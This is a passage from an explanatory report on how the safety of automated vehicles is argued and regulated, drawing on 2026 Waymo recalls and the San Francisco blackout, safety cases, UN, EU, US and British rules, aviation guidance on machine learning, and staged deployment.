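On two days in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

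The envelope should have excluded closed lanes, and the perturbation was a temporary change to the road. If the software did not recognise the zone, the false assumption was about perception. If it recognised the zone but entered it to avoid something else, the false assumption was that it would rank the dangers correctly. A test with cones alone might find only the first fault. Finding the second would require a simulation that combines cones with another hazard and varies both, much as the falsification example needed both a sensor error and weak brakes. This is again an inference, because the recall report does not discuss such tests.

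Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after cars had again entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred its cars from freeways a few days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recurrences on freeways and around school buses show that a successful test of one correction is little evidence that the system won't violate the same requirement in other ways.

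A clearer case of correct detection followed by a wrong action occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down but did not stop. The detection would have passed a component test. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo narrowed the operational design domain as an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. This protects the cars only if Waymo can predict where flooding will occur.

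### When cautious cars block a city

The seven cars in the Bay Area ran the same software and met similar conditions on the same day, so their errors were not independent. Human drivers share habits too, but a software update can change a whole fleet's behaviour overnight. Statistical intervals that assume independent failures can therefore be too narrow for a fleet. A fleet can also create a hazard even when every car behaves as its designers intended.

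On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests for confirmation came faster than its staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

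*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. At a public hearing, the officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

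Such a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. Waits stay short if the cars send 15 a minute, but if they send 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant. Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller outages, which fits this pattern, because a system's performance just below capacity is a poor guide to its performance just above it.

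A waiting car also holds up the traffic behind it, including other robotaxis. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. The surge that caused the obstruction also slowed the response to it by delaying answers on the hotline for emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of the hearing.

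Each car was arguably inside its own safety envelope, since it had stopped and was not about to hit anything, but the fleet had left a wider envelope that requires emergency vehicles to be able to get through. The perturbation, a loss of signals across a large area at once, exposed the false assumption that remote help would arrive quickly however many cars needed it. Waymo's account supports this reading, because the company says it set up the confirmation procedure during early deployment and is now adapting it to the size of its fleet. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

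A simulation of the fleet, its remote staff and a widespread outage would probably have revealed the problem, whereas testing one car at a dark intersection would not have, however realistic the simulator. Even the queue calculation could have shown the request rate at which the service would fail. No published investigation has confirmed this.

Waymo is giving its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check from some crossings. Any error in the new rule could also affect many cars during the same outage.

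## How regulators and assessors weigh the evidence

A proof, a simulated collision rate and a track test provide different kinds of evidence, so they can't simply be added up. An assessor must still weigh them together to decide whether a car may use public roads. Many regulators now expect the manufacturer to argue for approval in a safety case, and the assessor then looks for flaws in it.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

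A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that a car is acceptably safe on certain roads. An argument breaks this claim into narrower ones until a test, calculation or record can directly support each one. The assessor then looks for doubts. A doubt may concern the claim (someone has found a counterexample), the evidence (a speed sensor was out of calibration) or the inference from the evidence to the claim (the test track has better asphalt than the roads). Doubts about the inference are the easiest to overlook, because the claim and the evidence can each look sound.

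Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, want an assurance case to give "indefeasible" assurance, meaning that the assessor has examined the doubts and expects no credible new information to overturn the conclusion. They add that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that the methods used for everyday systems do not scale up to provide it.

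### A safety case for the braking car

Suppose the braking car is programmed to stop when its sensor reads 30 m. Its operational design domain is driving on roads at up to 15 m/s when no rain is falling. The top claim is that the car stops before reaching any stationary obstacle in this domain. The manufacturer offers a proof, a simulation result and a track test as evidence, all invented for this example.

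| Evidence | Claim it supports | Doubt | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that stopping from 15 m/s takes at most 26.25 m | The car stops in time if the true gap is at least 26.25 m when it orders the stop | The sensor may read too far | At a reading of 30 m, the sensor can read up to 14% too far without causing a collision |
| 3,000 random simulated approaches without a collision | Fewer than one approach in 1,000 ends in a collision, with 95% confidence | Simulated sensor errors may differ from real ones | The errors come from recordings of the real sensor |
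| 20 stops on a track, with at least 3 m to spare | The physical car behaves as the model predicts | Other cars may have weaker brakes | The test car had the most worn brake pads that the service rules allow |

Each reply is reasonable, but all three pieces of evidence depend on the car braking at 6 m/s². The proof assumes this figure, the simulator is set to it, and the track tests achieved it because the asphalt was dry. When rain stops, the car is back inside its stated domain while the road is still wet. If the brakes then achieve only 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h.

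The agreement between the three results is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an assessor thinks each result has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, all three would be misleading in only 1 in 1,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that some roads in the domain are too slippery, which would make all three results misleading, the chance of all three being misleading is at least 5%. The freight-train detectors had the same weakness when they shared a small proportion of their misses.

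The manufacturer has to make the road surface a separate claim and support it with tests on a wet track, because more tests on dry asphalt would not fix the argument. It could then either have the car detect a wet surface and treat it as outside its operating domain, or have the car order the stop at 39.2 m, the setting that covers both weak braking and a 10% range error.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

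On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports two votes on identical sets of rules, one under a 1958 agreement and the other under a 1998 agreement. The 62 parties to the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the US, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition.

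The first set, Regulation No. 185, is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified the 62 parties on 30 July that the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object by the end of January 2027. The second set, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must start its own process to adopt all or part of it, or give notice that it cannot.

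#### Acceptable risk

The regulation requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk. As a general concept, it must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules give no single method for this comparison. Under a proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept and could combine several approaches, none of which is presumed to be better than the others.

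One manufacturer might compare crash rates, while another compares its car's reactions with those of a simulated attentive driver. Letting manufacturers choose their test is useful for new kinds of vehicle, but it makes safety cases hard to compare. A car could also pass one test and fail the other if, for instance, it reacted faster than any person to a braking lorry but misread a school bus.

#### Safety case, testing and monitoring

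The manufacturer must submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) contrasts this requirement with rules that prescribe fixed test procedures. The session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) likewise describe drafts that rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail criteria.

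Manufacturers still have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which discusses the draft, they must show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand the tools' limits. The ISO specification for driving simulators could help them do so. The authority judges whether the test environments are suitable and may require demonstrations, audits or additional tests.

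The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling hazards. UN News (2026) reports that these must be audited and cover the system's whole life cycle. The manufacturer must monitor vehicles in use and report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. The vehicles must record safety-relevant data, which investigators need to reconstruct a crash like Cruise's second by second.

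The rules already need work. In documents that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises from an October meeting, British officials pointed out that some requirements have no provision for assessing them. They also suggested possible new requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support does not arrive, the problem that blocked streets in San Francisco. Japan asked whether systems that drive with a single AI model need their own rules, since their decisions are hard to reproduce or explain after an accident.

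### European, US and British rules

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Acceptable risk | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Safety case, audits and tests |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with amendments from March 2026 | No unreasonable risk | Manufacturer's documents, scenario tests and audits |
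| US performance requirements | In preparation | Not yet set | Planned tests of driving behaviour |
| Britain's Statement of Safety Principles | Draft, published in June 2026 | Equivalent to careful and competent human drivers | Behaviour at authorisation, then annual monitoring of the fleet |

#### The European Union

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 came four years before the UN rules and already combines tests with a safety management system and reports from vehicles in service. The manufacturer must document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. As adopted in 2022, the regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 25 mph, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the US average of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used.

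No manufacturer could demonstrate that figure by driving before approval, because the zero-failure bound requires 30 million hours without a death. Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law, describes a small-series limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. If 1,500 cars drove ten hours a day, they would need about five and a half years to reach that total. The numerical target can guide the design, but approval has to depend on the rest of the safety argument.

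*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the change removes the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself without a driver. Valet parking is a sensible place to start because a slow car in a car park can nearly always stop safely.

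#### The United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, but those standards do not yet cover how an automated system drives. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA now wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests that measure them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, says a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies.

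Fixed tests would make results easy to compare and leave less to an assessor's judgement than the UN approach does. But developers can tune a system to known tests, and a fixed list would probably not have included a pedestrian trapped under a car. A safety case can cover such hazards if its author thinks of them. Regulators can use both approaches. NHTSA has also proposed a chapter on safety cases for its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027.

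Vehicles that do not meet existing standards, such as those without manual controls, need an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new procedure in which the first permission covers only what the system can do now. The agency can later widen the permission, for instance from slow driving in one district to a larger area, or change its terms when a safety problem appears. NHTSA argues that conditions fixed for a vehicle's whole life do not suit software that keeps changing.

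#### Britain

The British government's consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. They include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, adapting to the weather, interacting safely with emergency services and staying within design limits. The government chose the standard of a careful and competent driver because it is higher than that of the average driver, who may be drunk or distracted, and because it matches the UN rules. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one.

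The draft contains no numerical target. The government expects early British fleets to be too small to produce statistically significant results, and a crash rate would be available only after the vehicle had been authorised. It therefore wants to test behaviour, reasoning that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers.

That reasoning is the weakest step in the draft. A driving examiner can infer a lot from a short test because the candidate is a person with ordinary eyesight and some understanding of the world. Neural networks can handle many situations well and then fail in one that looks similar, as the driving systems did with different pairs of roadside objects. In addition to the behaviour test, the British scheme requires vehicles to pass type approval, which will draw on the UN regulation.

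The tenth principle would make comparisons with human drivers more demanding by requiring data from comparable places and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's published benchmark would not meet this requirement because it includes all drivers. ITS UK, a transport-technology association, supports the principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

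### Aviation

Aviation authorities approve software only as part of a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software in its role in a specific function. Limits on failure rates are also far stricter in aviation than on the road. A catastrophic failure must not be expected during the entire life of all aircraft of one type, and no single fault may cause one.

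The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been adapting this system to machine learning. It published detailed guidance in a 2024 concept paper and its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. In the concept paper, EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain for the learned component as well as operating conditions for the whole system. For a runway detector, the component's domain might include ranges of distance, approach angle, brightness and image blur. Developers must show that their data cover this domain and that the model performs well on new data from it.

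EASA's guidance also covers robustness. Developers examine how the model responds to small input changes, unusual cases and inputs outside its domain, and the system must monitor during operation whether its inputs stay inside that domain. The guidance does not cover models that continue to learn in service, and neither do drafts of ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard from the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE. The drafts treat the learned model as one part of a larger component, whose requirements come from the safety assessment of the aircraft system.

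The link to the aircraft system is essential because most of these checks are component tests. A runway detector could pass all of them and still make small errors in the same direction throughout a landing. That pattern would count as a failure only under a requirement derived from the closed loop, such as a limit on accumulated position error. When the evidence for the learned component remains weak, designers can add run-time assurance.

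### How assurance arguments go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways assurance for AI can fail. It may address the wrong risks, use methods that are too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims to the public. They write mainly about general-purpose AI models but expect similar technology to replace custom software in narrower systems.

Bloomfield and Rushby's most useful evidence comes from aviation. They distinguish verification from requirements validation, which checks that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. They say that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, and that the failures they know of began with the requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the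 oncoming air.

A more accurate perception network, or a proof that the system met its existing specification, might not have removed the hazard in the Cruise collision or the San Francisco power cut.

Verification matters at least as much for AI as for conventional software. Aviation's good record concerns conventional software, which engineers can review line by line. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody has comparable knowledge of how a learned model works in each circumstance, so verification also becomes difficult. A car's failure to recognise a closed lane may be a failure of verification, because the requirement to stay out is obvious.

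They also warn against drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. A safety case for "the car" can omit the remote assistant who gives a wrong answer or the process that distributes software updates. They object to correcting a doubtful model only by adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse, and prefer an independent guard that engineers can verify to a high standard.

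### Approval and experiments on public roads

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that European type approval never resolves the uncertainty about automated cars. He identifies three responses in Regulation 2022/1426 to systems that regulators cannot fully inspect. The operational design domain limits where a car may drive, scenario tests examine the whole system instead of its parts, and monitoring continues after the car reaches the market. He concludes that testing and deployment have merged into an experiment on public roads, with the public as its subjects.

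This is largely right as a description. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the UN rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". Butler and Finelli's argument about the limits of testing also implies that approval does not settle the matter.

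Supporters of staged deployment accept some uncertainty and try to limit harm while they reduce that uncertainty. *Closing the Gaps*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, distinguishes residual uncertainty, which is what engineers still do not know about a complex system, from residual risk, which is the harm that may follow. A slow shuttle on a short route, for example, may pose little risk even if its software is poorly understood. The paper proposes keeping the risk acceptable while uncertainty remains, with criteria for deployment and continuous assurance afterwards. Its proposals cover management and regulation as well as technology.

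A small first stage can reveal that a car is seriously unsafe. Suppose 100 cars each drive ten hours a day for a year, or 365,000 hours. At the EU's indicative rate, they would cause an expected 0.04 deaths. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, the expected number would be 0.37, which still leaves a 69% chance of a year without a death. Injuries are more informative. If they are 70 times as common as deaths, as in the US figures, the dangerous cars would cause about 26 injuries instead of about three. The operator would notice the problem within months, before thousands of cars had it.

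Near misses could provide an even earlier warning. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). Judged by following distance, a randomly chosen crash would look more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The recordings came from human drivers, however, and automated cars may show different warning signs before a crash.

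These calculations support staged deployment only if someone acts on the results. A manufacturer under commercial pressure can dismiss the latest injuries as exceptional, so the permission should state in advance which results will stop the expansion. The problem of consent also remains, because pedestrians, unlike passengers, do not choose to be exposed to a robotaxi. Their only protection is a regulator that can see the data and restrict the fleet.

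Some hazards also depend on the number of cars. A hundred robotaxis would not have overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut, so a successful stage with a small fleet could not have ruled out that failure. Before each expansion, the operator needs a new analysis of the larger fleet that covers staff, software updates and the city's emergency services.
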